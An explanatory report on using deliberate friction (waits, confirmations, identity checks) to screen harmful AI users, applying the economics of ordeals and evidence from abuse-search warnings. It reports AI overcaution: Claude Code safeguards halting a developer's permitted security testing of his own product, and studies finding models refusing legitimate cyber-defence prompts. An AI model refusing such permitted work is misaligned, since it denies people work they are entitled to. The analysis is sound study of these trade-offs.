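# Deliberate friction as a screening tool in AI interfaces, and its costs

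## What is deliberate friction, and what is it supposed to sort?

Deliberate friction is the practice of making a product slower or harder to use on purpose. In AI systems it may be a second button to press before an answer appears, a question about what the answer is for, a wait, or a request for a passport. Designers add it for two reasons. Some want to protect users from their own haste, especially from overreliance, which means accepting an AI's output when it is wrong. Others want to keep dangerous help away from people who would misuse it. The second aim is much harder to design for, because the same obstacle has to stop some people and let others through.

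Interface designers have mostly treated friction as a defect. In *Exploring a Behavioral Model of "Positive Friction" in Human-AI Interaction*, Chen and Schmidt (2024) attribute this to the standard advice to "make it easy", and cite Amazon's One-Click purchasing as a case where ease removed a useful pause. The definition most suited to AI is in *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions*, by Collins, Chen and colleagues (2024), who adapted it from the sociologist Amitai Etzioni. They define friction as a deliberate design element that increases "the time, effort, or cognitive load" of getting an AI-generated output by prompting the user to think consciously about the task. This is too narrow for some of what companies now do, since a passport check takes time but does not prompt the user to think about the task. More broadly, friction is any deliberate design element that adds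 time, effort or thought before a user gets an output or completes an action.

Collins and colleagues distinguish friction, which makes an output harder to get, from restriction, which makes it unavailable. Other researchers define friction differently. In *Better Slow than Sorry*, İnan, Sicilia and colleagues (2025) count as positive friction any intentional move that slows a conversation for the sake of a better long-term result, even one the user finds intrusive. *Frictive Policy Optimization for LLMs* (2026) treats friction as something the model does in conversation, ranging from clarifying questions through challenges to outright refusal. For sorting people, it seems better to exclude flat refusal, because it gives the user nothing to choose. A refusal that the user can undo by rephrasing, waiting or applying for an exemption does act as friction, because some people will accept the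 extra effort or delay.

### The forms it takes

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) notes that the request "find vulnerabilities in my code" could be part of responsible patching or preparation for an attack. A defender and an attacker can send a chatbot exactly the same words, and "my" doesn't prove that the code belongs to the sender.

The mildest response, other than simply answering, is to ask the user for confirmation. Collins and colleagues did this in a quiz. When a user asked for the model's answer, the quiz showed a second button, the question "Do you really want to see the prediction?", and an estimate of the user's own score beside the model's. For the code request, the user might click a button to confirm that they own the code. An agent can run commands and edit files as well as write text, so the user confirms its actions. A developer guide from OpenAI advises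 builders of cybersecurity agents to pause ambiguous or high-risk changes for human approval.

With a counterargument, the chatbot raises an objection before giving a result. It might reply that probing a live service without permission can take it offline, and ask why the user thinks the test is safe. A reflection prompt is gentler and only asks the user's purpose, such as what they will do with the findings. Phone software designers have used such prompts for years, for instance in an app that makes people state their intention each time they unlock the screen.

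An interface can add friction without words by delaying its response. One well-known research design held back an AI's suggestion for 30 seconds so that users could form their own view first. Some commercial products also have delays, though for a different reason. An OpenAI help page tells users that some requests in cybersecurity and biology need "additional safety checks, which can take extra time", and that they can retry with a faster but less capable model. This delay comes from the checks, but users may still differ in whether they wait for the stronger model or switch to the faster one.

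Required effort makes the user do extra work to get the output. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) built one interface that rejected prompts of fewer than 20 words and another that blurred the answer unless the user held down four keys at once. An identity check makes the user prove who they are or what work they do before the system gives a fuller answer. AI companies now run verified-access programmes of this kind for security work.

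Chen and Gero also looked for order in the earlier literature. They collected 24 papers from the previous five years, found 73 distinct designs in them, and asked of each what it made users do that the ordinary interface did not. Most fitted one of three mechanisms:

- Eliciting a contribution: the user supplies information, reasoning or action beyond the usual, as with reflection prompts and minimum prompt lengths.
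- Restricting access: the system delays, gates or withholds something it would otherwise show at once, as with waits and second buttons.
- Reshaping output: the system changes the amount, form or role of what it presents, as with a chatbot that only criticises or asks questions.

Four designs used two mechanisms, and Chen and Gero filed those that fitted none under "Other". An identity check would count as restricting access, but none of the 73 designs makes users prove who they are. This is unsurprising, because the search used terms such as "self-control", "self-regulation" and "lockout", so the collection consists largely of tools for people who scroll too long, share too fast or rely too heavily on a machine. Anyone who wants to use the same mechanisms against malicious users is borrowing them from a field where the designs were mostly meant for other users.

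### Sorting, changing and collecting evidence

A single friction can sort people by what they will put up with, change what a person does by making them think, and collect evidence about users. Discussions of friction often fail to distinguish these functions.

An AI interface might make users wait ten minutes before it shows them a vulnerability report. If attackers tend to leave and defenders tend to stay, the wait has sorted them. Economists following Nichols and Zeckhauser call this kind of wait an ordeal, meaning a burden that a person must bear to qualify for something and that benefits nobody directly. If instead an angry ex-employee reconsiders during the ten minutes and decides not to attack, the wait has changed one person's conduct without sorting anybody. Most writing on positive friction is about this second effect. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*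 (2026), for example, presents small deliberate slowdowns as a way to interrupt automatic responses and encourage more effortful reasoning.

Both effects reduce the number of harmful requests that go through, but an experiment on drinking water in Zambia shows how to separate them. In *Can Higher Prices Stimulate Product Use?*, Ashraf, Berry and Shapiro (2007) tested whether charging for a chlorine solution "changes the mix of buyers" or makes a given buyer use more of it. Sellers went door to door to about 1,260 households and offered a bottle at a randomly chosen price. Households that agreed to buy then received a random discount, so two families who had accepted the same offer could pay different amounts. According to a summary by Innovations for Poverty Action, a 10% higher offer price was associated with 4% more use among buyers, which is sorting. The price a family finally paid had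 no detectable effect on how much it used.

The cost in Zambia was money and the hidden trait was harmless, so the result does not carry over to AI, but a company could use the same design. It could announce waits of different lengths, record who agrees to stay, and then waive the wait at random for some of those who agreed. Among users whose wait was waived, any difference between those who had accepted a long wait and those who had accepted a short one would come from sorting. Among users who had accepted the same wait, any difference between those who waited and those who were spared would come from the waiting.

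A separate function of friction is to collect evidence about the user. A stated purpose gives a reviewer or a classifier (a program that labels requests as suspect or not) something to read. A passport gives the company a name to ban or report. One online community in Chen and Gero's collection uses a newcomer's track record, hiding its riskier features until other members have recognised the newcomer's helpful conduct. The burden on the user is incidental to this function. Unlike a wait, which sorts people only because it takes time, a check would collect the same evidence if it were instant.

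### Why a test of care is not a test of intent

Many frictions favor users who are patient, attentive and willing to explain themselves. Being careful in these ways is different from meaning well, and a person can do either without the other. In this report, including the table, a benign user is someone whose request would be acceptable if its purpose were known, and a harmful user is someone whose request would not be.

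| | Benign | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **Careful** | An engineer who tests her own service and checks every finding before she patches | A criminal who plans an intrusion, reads every warning and verifies each step |
| **Careless** | A student who pastes in coursework and accepts whatever comes back | A dismissed employee who wants to break something tonight |

The careful criminal will wait ten minutes, write a plausible purpose and click the confirmation. The careless student may give up. A little arithmetic shows how far this goes. Suppose that a friction lets through a share *p* of careful users and a smaller share *q* of careless ones. Let *b* be the proportion of benign users who are careful, and *h* the proportion of harmful users who are. Then the pass rate of benign users exceeds that of harmful users by

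(*p* − *q*) × (*b* − *h*).

If benign and harmful users are equally careful, the friction lets through the same share of each, however well it detects care. If harmful users are more careful, it lets through a larger share of them. In a made-up example, the friction passes 90% of careful users and 40% of careless ones, and half of benign users but four fifths of harmful users are careful. Then 65% of benign users and 80% of harmful users get through. A better test of care would widen that gap.

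The formula also depends on careful people tolerating friction, which they may not. *Drag or Traction* (2026), a study of designers who used AI to generate ideas, describes a participant who copied the AI's output verbatim when nothing stood in the way, and who rejected friction outright. That person was careless, benign and unwilling to put up with friction. A software engineer who blogs as ./techtipsy was equally unwilling but, by his own account, careful. In *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), he writes that he asked Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to look for security flaws in a product he controls. It found one, which took a single line to fix, but safeguards then stopped the work and referred him to an exemption programme that required identification and several working days. He did not apply. The German trade site KIberblick reports in *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit*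 (2026) that he finished the job with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. This is one man's experience, and he does not name the Claude model involved. But it suggests that willingness to put up with friction is a third trait, distinct from care and intent, and the one that friction acts on most directly.

### Hidden information and the two kinds of error

Economists would describe the vulnerability request as a problem of hidden information, because the user knows its purpose and the company does not. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), written for that year's economics prize, describes two remedies. In signalling, the informed side spends money or effort to reveal what it knows, as when able workers get an education mainly to show their ability. In screening, the uninformed side offers a menu and lets people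 sort themselves. For example, when an insurer offers a cheap policy with a high deductible and an expensive one with full cover, low-risk customers tend to choose the first. *Sorting Out the Differences Between Signaling and Screening Models* (Stiglitz and Weiss, 1990) distinguishes the two by who moves first, the informed side in signalling and the uninformed side in screening. A defender who volunteers a signed contract for the security test is therefore signalling, while a company that offers a limited answer now or a full one after a check is screening.

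A signal can separate two types of user only if it is sufficiently harder for one type to send than for the other, and a bare assertion is equally easy for both. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) ran 2,390 prompts from a student cyber-defence competition through three models from 2024 and found that claims of authorisation were worse than useless. The models refused 21.8% of prompts that included a claim such as "I'm on the blue team", against 11.6% of the rest. When the researchers reworded those prompts to remove the refused claims, the refusal rate on the same tasks fell to 13.7%. They suspect that the models had learned to associate such claims with attempts to trick them. Newer models may behave differently, but an attacker can still type the same claim into any of them.

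The topic of a request is not enough to identify malicious intent either. For *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) wrote 115 sets of prompts in which the task stays the same while the stated intent varies from benign to ambiguous to malicious. They tested 20 models and found that models often failed to behave safely on at least one prompt in a set, and that rewording an ambiguous prompt could change the outcome. The malicious prompts make the intent explicit, but a competent attacker would send the ambiguous or benign version instead.

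A system that has to guess whether a request is harmful will make two kinds of error. A false positive is a benign request that it treats as harmful, and a false negative is a harmful request that it lets through. Every prompt in the competition data came from a legitimate defender, so all the refusals that Campbell and colleagues counted, including evasive and watered-down answers, were false positives. The refusal rate was 12.2% overall and 22.7% for vulnerability assessment. The ./techtipsy case looks like another false positive, since KIberblick notes that Anthropic's usage policy expressly allows for security research on one's own systems. Friction makes such errors milder but also harder to see, because a defender who gets the report after a ten-minute wait loses that time but doesn't appear in refusal statistics.

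The number of false positives a system produces for each attacker it catches depends heavily on the base rate, the share of requests that are harmful. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, illustrates this with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for the sick and the healthy alike, and a disease that affects one person in 10,000. If the same figures applied to requests, a million requests would include 100 harmful ones. The test would flag 99 of them, but also 9,999 of the 999,900 benign ones, so only about 1% of flagged requests would be harmful. At a base rate of one in 100, the proportion would rise to half. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* explains that when hackers are a small share of a computer network's users, a user who sets off an alarm may still be more likely innocent than not,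 even if the detector is good. Acting on every alarm is then expensive, and ignoring them all makes the detector pointless. Much of the appeal of friction is that it offers an option between these two, because a company that cannot tell defenders from attackers can ask both to do something extra and see who does it.

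## When does a cost separate careful users from harmful ones?

Welfare agencies faced this problem long before AI companies did. They want to help people in need but cannot always tell who they are. One option is to make every applicant do something tiresome first. Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982), in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, explained how that could help. In their example, two people are eligible for the same transfer, which would give one of them 100 units of well-being and the other only 10. If applying takes 11 units of well-being from each, the first person applies because they still gain 89, while the second does not because they would lose 1. The agency can separate the two without knowing which is which, as long as it sets the burden between 10 and 100 units.

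The trouble people are put through is a deadweight cost, a loss to one person that is no gain to another. The argument for accepting it is that it improves targeting efficiency, which is how well those who get through match those who were meant to. Here the two people bear the same cost and differ only in what they stand to gain. That difference is not enough to keep out impostors, who pretend to qualify and may want the money as much as anyone. For restrictions in general, Nichols and Zeckhauser required "substantially greater costs on impostors than on intended recipients". In their example of work requirements, someone with few alternatives gives up little by taking a menial job at low pay, while someone with a concealed income gives up the hours in which he earns it. They also conceded that real populations are more complicated than pairs of people, so any workable restriction will let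 in some impostors and shut out some intended recipients.

Most of their paper concerns restrictions milder than ordeals, and one example shows how a restriction can burden intended recipients only slightly but impostors heavily. Suppose that one person earns 2 for each unit of effort and another earns 1. The government wants to tax the first and pay the second, but it sees only their incomes, so the high earner could cut his hours and collect the payment himself. Without a limit on recipients' incomes, the government can pay at most 1.25 before the high earner is tempted to do this. If it limits recipients to an income of 3.6, it can raise the payment to 1.575. The limit hardly hurts the low earner, who would otherwise earn about 4.2, but the high earner would have to cut his income from nearly 11 to qualify. The low earner ends up better off than without the limit.

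An AI company could copy this by letting its coding agent test only one product at a time. The limit would barely affect an engineer defending one product, but it would be a nuisance to someone scanning thousands of strangers' systems. A plain wait lacks this advantage because it delays every user equally from the first minute.

### The separating condition

Suppose that a user values an answer at *v* dollars and that each minute of friction costs her *k* dollars in time and annoyance. She accepts *t* minutes of friction if *v* is at least *t* × *k*, so the longest friction she will put up with is *v*/*k* minutes. To keep harmful users out and let benign ones in, *t* must be above the harmful users' limit and no higher than the benign users' limit. Such a *t* exists only if

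*v*/*k* for benign users > *v*/*k* for harmful users.

Whether friction separates careful users from harmful ones depends on how much the answer is worth to each group and how much the friction costs them. Their intentions matter only if they affect those two amounts.

Suppose everyone's time is worth $0.50 a minute. An impulsive harasser values a cruel image of a classmate at $0.50, while a graphic designer values an image for a client at $10. The harasser will wait up to one minute and the designer up to 20, so any delay above one minute and up to 20 will deter the harasser but not the designer.

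A student who values help with an assignment at $2 would give up after four minutes, while a criminal who values help with an intrusion at $500 would give up after 1,000 minutes, or nearly 17 hours. Any delay long enough to stop the criminal would stop the student first. The table shows all four people using the same service.

| User | Value of the answer | Longest wait accepted | 2-minute delay | 10-minute delay | 1,001-minute delay |
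|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harasser | $0.50 | 1 minute | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves |
| Student | $2 | 4 minutes | Stays | Leaves | Leaves |
| Designer | $10 | 20 minutes | Stays | Stays | Leaves |
| Criminal | $500 | 1,000 minutes | Stays | Stays | Leaves |

The two-minute delay stops the harasser with little inconvenience to the student. Lengthening it to ten minutes drives the student away without stopping any more harmful users. Delays might behave similarly with larger groups, where a useful measure is the share of benign users who stay minus the share of harmful users who stay. If half of harmful users resemble the harasser and half resemble the criminal, a two-minute delay stops the first half, but stopping the rest takes a delay of at least 17 hours.

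To stop the criminal while keeping the student, a company would need friction that costs the criminal more than $125 a minute, the rate at which four minutes would cost $500. That is over 250 times what it costs the student. Hardly anyone's time is worth $7,500 an hour, so the extra cost would have to come from something else, such as the risk of arrest from handing over a passport.

In *Strategic Sorting*, a paper on health care, Zeckhauser (2019) returned to ordeals, and his examples show how easily both *v* and *k* can be misjudged. He imagines a free clinic that wants to serve people who are both poor and seriously ill, and that uses a waiting line to sort them. Mildly ill people do not think the wait is worthwhile, and seriously ill middle-class people value their time too highly and pay for faster care elsewhere, so only the intended patients remain. The middle-class patients need treatment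 just as badly, but *v* is how much more they value this clinic than their next-best option. The same is true of *v* in an AI interface. The engineer ./techtipsy, who switched to an open-weight model, badly wanted his product fixed but did not much care whether Claude was the one to fix it.

The clinic works because its intended patients have time to spare. Zeckhauser warns that waiting sorts people poorly when the cost of waiting varies a lot for other reasons. A severely ill single mother with three young children may be unable to wait, while someone who likes reading magazines may not mind waiting an hour. As *k* approaches zero, *v*/*k* grows without limit, and even a person who hardly wants the service will sit through any delay. A user who sends a request and goes to make lunch has a *k* near zero, as does software that waits on someone's behalf.

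He also calculates how large an ordeal should be if a service costs 10 to provide but sells for 1. This depends on the elasticity of demand, meaning the percentage fall in use when the total cost to the user rises by 1%. At an elasticity of 2 the best ordeal is worth 17, at 0.2 it is worth 0.8, and at 0.11 there should be none. For example, people don't have gall bladder surgery because it is cheap, so an ordeal would burden the patients without turning any away. Someone planning an intrusion would probably respond to an ordeal more like these patients than like an impulse buyer.

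### One check or many waits

A one-time verification that takes $20 worth of time and trouble costs $20 per use for someone who needs the system once, but 2 cents per use for someone who uses it 1,000 times. By contrast, the total cost of a six-second wait before every answer grows with use. At $0.50 a minute, the wait costs 5 cents for one use and $50 for 1,000.

Suppose someone plans *N* uses of a service, each worth *w* to them. A one-time cost *F* deters them if *N* × *w* is less than *F*, so it deters people who expect little total value from the service. A per-use cost *c* deters them if *w* is less than *c*, however many uses they plan, so it deters even people who want many answers of little value each.

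A $20 check and a six-second wait deter different kinds of misuse. A harasser who wants one image, worth $0.50 to him, will not go through the check, but he will wait six seconds. A spammer who wants to send 100,000 messages, each worth a tenth of a cent, stands to make $100 and will accept the check. The wait would make his spam unprofitable if he had to sit through it, because the time spent on each message would be worth 50 times what the message earns. Neither measure deters a criminal who stands to make $500 from a single intrusion.

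Each design also deters benign users who resemble its target. The check deters the student who has a single question worth $2 to them, and the wait deters a linguist who wants to label 100,000 sentences if each label is worth only a tenth of a cent to her.

A company can make a one-time cost fall more heavily on harmful users if it can detect some misuse afterwards. Suppose it closes an account after about ten abusive messages, and the abuser has to pass the $20 check again to open another. Each abusive message then costs him about $2, while a benign user still pays only once. This comes closer to what Nichols and Zeckhauser asked for, because the cost now depends on what the user does. It works only if the company recognises a returning abuser's misuse reasonably often and he cannot buy a verified account for less than $20.

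A per-use cost makes a person choose which of her uses are worth it. Zeckhauser notes that someone who always faces a long wait at the doctor's office will skip the visits that matter least. In an AI interface, a benign user might drop idle requests, but she might also drop second checks of an answer she already has. A one-time cost doesn't have this effect, because afterwards she has no reason to limit her requests.

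The same choice arises in *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026), a proposal for websites to test whether a visitor is an AI agent or a simple script. A visitor could use a language model to pass one test and then do everything else with a simple script. More frequent tests would make continued access more expensive, but would also burden ordinary agents more. The paper recommends deciding how often to test together with what a pass permits. For an AI company, that could mean one check for a month of ordinary coding help and a new check for each request to attack a live system.

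### When the cost is mental effort

The ordeals that economists have studied most take time, but many AI frictions require thought instead. *Who Is Screened Out?*, Deshpande and Li's study of US disability benefits, includes a short model in which changing the ordeal from time to thought alone reverses how applicants are sorted.

The model has two groups, people who are able to work and people who are not. Within each group, people differ in how much they like or dislike work, and these tastes are spread evenly over a fixed range. A person applies for benefits if the benefits, minus the cost of applying, are worth more to them than working. Because tastes are spread evenly, raising the cost of applying stops a share of each group from applying, equal to the increase divided by the width of the range. The group that faces the larger increase therefore loses a larger share.

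Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the range is $100 wide. A queue costs an able person $20 in lost earnings and a disabled person $10, so applications fall by 20 percentage points among the able and 10 among the disabled. Targeting improves, as Nichols and Zeckhauser expected. A complicated form costs an able person $5 worth of effort and a disabled person $25. Applications now fall by 5 points among the able and 25 among the disabled, which worsens targeting because the programme is meant for disabled people.

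How much each group gains from the benefits does not affect these changes, because an even spread puts equal shares of both groups close to giving up. Gains did matter in the two-person example of 100 and 10, because someone who gains 100 is not close to giving up over a cost of 11. Both cases can arise, so a designer needs to know how many benign users are close to giving up as well as what the friction costs them.

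A statement of purpose or a minimum prompt length is more like the form than the queue, because it takes a fluent writer seconds and may defeat someone working in a second language. Professional fraudsters are also practised at writing plausible explanations. In *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (2026), a theoretical paper on selection, skill at manipulating an application similarly changes how hard it is to qualify without directly changing how good a match the applicant is. Mental effort might still deter impulsive users more than careful ones, since someone in a rage may find it harder than usual to write three calm sentences about his aims.

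Deshpande and Li add a second model, built to explain what happened when Social Security offices closed, in which making it harder to apply screens out people with moderately severe conditions. The model assumes that wages depend on health or skill, whichever is worse. The sickest people keep applying because they are likely to get benefits and could earn little otherwise. The healthiest potential applicants may also keep applying, because they tend to be unskilled and could earn little too. If AI users behave similarly, a longer wait will not remove the least deserving first, and could leave a mixture of those with the greatest need and those with nothing better to do.

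### What is left for those who get through

A two-minute delay and a 19-minute delay let through the same people, including the graphic designer but not the harasser. The designer's image is worth $10 to her, but the shorter delay uses $1 worth of her time and the longer one uses $9.50 worth.

Yang, Dworczak and Akbarpour (2024), in *Comparison of Screening Devices*, treat this as a separate test of an ordeal. The first test is targeting, or whether the right people get the good. The second is what they call rent provision, the value that recipients keep after paying the cost of the ordeal. Both depend on the ratio of value to cost, the same *v*/*k* as in the separating condition. If a company sets the delay just long enough to put off harmful users, a benign user keeps the fraction

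1 − (harmful users' *v*/*k*) ÷ (benign users' *v*/*k*).

If the harasser will wait at most one minute and the careful user at most 20, the designer keeps 95% of the value. If the harasser will wait 19 minutes, the designer keeps only 5%. A wait can separate the two users in both cases, but it is hardly worth using in the second.

The paper's main example shows how far the two tests can diverge. An agency can afford to give $1 each to two thirds of a population split equally between poor, middle-class and rich people. It values a dollar of benefit at 3 for a poor person, 1 for a middle-class person and 0 for a rich person. With perfect information it could achieve a benefit of 1.33 per person in the population, and with a lottery 0.89.

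Ordeal A costs a poor person 98 cents, a middle-class person 99 cents and a rich person $1. It keeps out only the rich, so targeting is perfect. But the poor keep just 2 cents of the dollar and the middle class 1 cent, and the total is about 0.02 per head, far worse than the lottery. At full strength, ordeal B would cost a poor person 1 cent, a middle-class person $2 and a rich person $1. The agency uses it at half strength, which keeps out the middle class and lets in the rich. The targeting is worse, but the poor keep almost the whole dollar and the total is 0.995.

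The example applies only partly to misuse. If a rich person collects the dollar, the agency has wasted a dollar, but an attacker who collects a working exploit may do many times more damage than he gains from it. The model can't represent that damage because its weights don't go below zero. A company that counted the damage might well prefer ordeal A, or give the exploit to nobody. The example is more useful for mild misuse, where letting a few harmful users through does less harm than exhausting everyone else.

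Yang and colleagues also derive some less obvious results for the case where the thing on offer is money:

- Doubling an ordeal's cost for everyone makes no difference, because the agency can halve its length and sort people just as before.
- Adding a second ordeal makes things worse if its cost has nothing to do with need. A company that piles a puzzle and a form on top of a wait may be doing this.
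- Letting people pay someone else a fixed price to complete the ordeal also makes things worse. It caps the cost for those who found the ordeal hardest, so the agency has to make it harder for everyone to keep demand down.

They suggest measuring both tests by varying the length of a wait. How quickly demand falls as the wait grows indicates how much value recipients keep, and the mix of people who remain indicates how well the wait targets the right users. An AI company could get the first measurement from its logs in a week. The second requires knowing which users are harmful. The company would not need the wait if it knew that, so it would have to rely on a partial substitute, such as accounts it later banned.

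### Is a delay an ordeal or a damage?

The calculations so far assume that a minute of delay costs a user the same however much she values the answer. *Screening with damages and ordeals* (Tokarski, 2026) uses the word "ordeal" only for costs of this kind. A damage hurts people in proportion to how much they value the good. Someone who values the good at *v*, receives it at quality *x* (between 0 and 1), and completes an ordeal that costs *c* gains *x* × *v* − *c*.

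By this definition, standing in a queue is an ordeal, since it wastes an hour but leaves the good intact. A waiting list for a flat is a damage, because people go without the flat while they wait, and that loss is greatest for those who want it most. Zeckhauser made a similar distinction in health care between an "idle wait" in the doctor's office and a "schedule wait" for the appointment, during which a patient may suffer or get worse.

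A ten-minute delay in an AI interface is mainly an ordeal if the user has to keep a window in front of her and click every minute. If she can do other work and come back, she loses almost no working time but gets the answer later. Most chatbot delays are probably of this second kind, so multiplying minutes by an hourly wage overstates the burden on some users and greatly understates it on others.

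Suppose a company values a vulnerability report at $5,000 today, during a break-in, and at $500 tomorrow. A criminal planning an intrusion for next month values it at $500 on either day. A one-day delay that requires only waiting costs the company $4,500 and the criminal nothing. The loss here depends on urgency, whereas in Tokarski's model it is proportional to value. Urgent users include the harasser who wants to hurt someone tonight, which is the best argument for such delays, but also defenders under attack.

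Even where Tokarski's assumption fits, damages look like a poor choice for simple rationing. He proves that if only one good is scarce and everyone has the same alternative, any scheme that uses damages leaves some people worse off, and nobody better off, than a scheme that uses ordeals alone. Suppose everyone can get an answer worth $6 from another tool, and a company wants to serve only users who value its own answer at more than $10. It can impose an ordeal that costs $4, or it can cut the quality of the answer to 60%. Either way, a user who values the full answer at $10 ends up with $6, the same as from the other tool. A user who values it at $100 keeps $96 under the ordeal but only $60 under the damage, a $40 loss imposed to discourage people who value the answer far less than she does.

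With two goods the result can change, because ordeals and damages sort people differently. The choice OpenAI offers between a slow safety check and a weaker model is an example. Suppose one user values the stronger model's answer at $100 and the weaker one's at $90, while another values them at $10 and $2. If the stronger model comes with an ordeal equivalent to losing $9, the first user still chooses it ($91 against $90), but the second takes the weaker model ($2 against $1). If the company instead uses a delay that halves the value of the stronger model's answer, the first user switches to the weaker model ($90 against $50) and the second stays with the stronger one ($5 against $2). The ordeal selects people by the difference between their two values, and the damage by the ratio. Tokarski shows that damages are sometimes the best option in such cases, though he also gives conditions on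 how values are distributed under which ordeals alone remain best.

All of this assumes that the people who value the good most are the ones to serve. If the high-value user is a criminal, a cost that rises with value takes more from the criminal than from other users, but it may not drive the criminal away. Cutting quality in half takes $250 from the criminal and $1 from the student, which leaves an answer worth $250 to the criminal and $1 to the student. If both could get an answer worth $1.50 elsewhere, the student would leave and the criminal would stay.

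A more promising approach is to remove a part of the answer that only harmful users want. Nichols and Zeckhauser described a similar approach for housing benefits. If an agency replaces part of a cash benefit with a modest flat, people who really are poor lose nothing, because they would have rented one anyway. Impostors with hidden incomes live in better housing, so they value the flat at less than it costs. Similarly, a chatbot could explain a security flaw and write the patch but withhold a working exploit. Most attackers would lose a good deal, while most defenders would lose little. Some defenders, though, need the exploit to convince a sceptical manager that the flaw is real.

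### When to leave the ordeal out

A company that can charge money may not need ordeals. If users value their time at $0.50 a minute, a $20 fee deters the same users as a 40-minute wait, but the company can spend the fee, while nobody can use the time lost to waiting.

In *Costly Multidimensional Screening*, Yang (2025) shows that, under certain conditions, a seller who sets prices should never also impose a burdensome hurdle if customers who value the product more also tend to find the hurdle easier. He illustrates this with an insurer that has equal numbers of low-risk and high-risk customers. Low-risk customers value full cover at 2 and cost nothing to insure, while high-risk customers value it at 3 and cost 2.5. If the insurer charges 2 without a hurdle, everyone buys, and its average profit is 0.75 per customer.

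Now suppose the insurer moves to the top floor of a building without a lift. If the stairs cost low-risk customers nothing and high-risk ones 1, the high-risk customers no longer gain from buying. The insurer sells only to the low-risk half and makes an average profit of 1. If it uses a queue instead, and high-risk customers have more free time, the wait is harder on the low-risk customers it wants to keep. Yang tries a menu in which a cheap plan with less cover requires a wait, and the profit drops to 0.625. He proves that no other use of the queue would earn more than charging 2 without one.

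There is a strong argument against using friction for ordinary rationing of an AI service. If businesses with valuable uses also have staff to fill in forms, a subscription price will sort users and the forms will only add waste. *Screening Frontiers* (2026) similarly concludes that an ordeal used alongside a tax is worthwhile only if it sorts people in the right direction and also makes the tax better at sorting them. Friction that stops only people whom the price has already stopped would fail the second requirement.

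Variety can further weaken the case for friction. *No Screening is More Efficient with Multiple Objects* (2024) finds that an ordeal tends to achieve less as the number of different kinds of scarce goods grows. With more to choose from, fewer people place a low value on their favourite option, so there is less to gain from finding out who wants theirs most. A general-purpose chatbot similarly offers nearly everyone something they want, although its answers are not scarce in the same way.

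Yang's result may not hold for misuse, because it depends on what he calls the surplus condition. Under this condition, if giving one customer more of the product creates value overall, counting both sides' gains and costs, then giving more to any customer who wants it more strongly also creates value. This is reasonable for most products but fails for the criminal, who would pay $500 for help that nobody should give him. Yang notes that when the condition fails, costly hurdles can be profitable even if high-value customers find them easy, so friction could still work against misuse in principle. But a price would not screen out the criminal either, because any fee high enough to deter him is over $500, and the student leaves at anything above $2.

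## Do warnings and waiting periods stop people from doing harm?

A warning or short delay could stop impulsive misuse, which comes from a brief or half-formed wish, because the interruption only has to outlast the wish. Someone who is furious with a former partner, or curious about something illegal, may badly want help at midnight but have lost interest by morning. An interruption merely postpones determined misuse, which comes from a settled purpose. A criminal who values help with an intrusion at $500 will still value it at $500 after a ten-minute wait. Most of the evidence on how people respond to such interruptions comes from outside AI, from pornography sites, social media and gun sales.

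### Warnings on searches for abuse material

One of the largest warning schemes ran on Pornhub in the United Kingdom. From February 2021, a warning appeared when a user searched for a term that the site's owner, Aylo, linked to child sexual abuse material. It said that such material is illegal and gave details of Stop It Now, an anonymous support service. In March 2022, a scripted chatbot, limited to buttons and prewritten replies, began appearing with the warning. The Internet Watch Foundation's *reThink Chatbot evaluation*, a summary by the charity that developed the chatbot, puts the list of banned terms at more than 28,000.

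Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues (2024), in *reThink Chatbot Evaluation*, a University of Tasmania report, examined 2,178,513 browsing sessions that triggered at least one warning between May 2022 and April 2023. Almost 82% of them triggered only one, and the report calls these the "desist" group. A "persist" group of 5,637 sessions, about 0.26%, kept searching for abuse material however often the warning appeared. (The report also gives a figure of 0.15%, which fits the sessions with eight or more warnings.)

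The label "desist" may overstate the warning's effect. A session is tied to one browser's cookie, so a person who opens a private window or switches devices starts a new session. About 69% of the warned sessions lasted less than a day. In 729,712 sessions, the user's first action on the site triggered the warning and no later search did. Those sessions averaged fewer than three searches, so there was little chance of a second warning whether or not the first had changed anyone's mind. Users who began this way also watched about as many videos as other warned users, so the warning did not generally make them leave the site.

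The better evidence comes from switching the chatbot on and off. In July 2021, with the warning alone, 0.101% of searches triggered it. The share was 0.080% in July 2022, with the chatbot added, and 0.088% in July 2023, when the chatbot was off for about four weeks. The share fell by about a fifth from 2021 to 2022, but some of that fall probably had other causes, because the share was also lower in July 2023 than in July 2021, both without the chatbot. A steady decline between those two months would have put the share at about 0.094% in July 2022 without the chatbot. On that assumption, the chatbot reduced the share by about 15%.

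Even this estimate is uncertain. Aylo's warning had new wording by July 2023, so the two months without the chatbot were not quite alike. After the chatbot returned in August, the share of searches that triggered a warning did not differ significantly from its level in the original warning-only period, but Scanlan and colleagues had less than a month of data from after its return. They also had no data from before the first warning, so they could estimate only what the chatbot added to the warning, not the effect of the warning itself.

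A search that triggers the warning does not always come from someone looking for abuse material. Some of the terms clearly refer to it, but others are ambiguous, and one user told the chatbot that they had searched for "child" by accident. Some people who later contacted the helpline had seen a single warning and were terrified that the police were coming, while others wanted technical support to remove the warning. A person who stopped searching may also have concluded that Pornhub did not have the material and looked elsewhere. Scanlan and colleagues acknowledge this possible displacement, but they could not track users to other sites.

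Few people accepted the offer of help. About 2.8 million displays of the chatbot led to 1,656 requests for information and 490 visits to the Stop It Now website, or one visit for every 5,700 displays. Ahmia, a search engine for the Tor network, which hides users' locations, had far more success. Protect Children's *Preventive Pathways* (2026) describes a 140-day experiment in 2025 in which Ahmia blocked more than 3 million searches for abuse material and showed a warning with a link to anonymous help. People clicked the link in 12% of cases. They may have clicked more often because anonymity made it feel safer and because the blocked search left them with less else to do.

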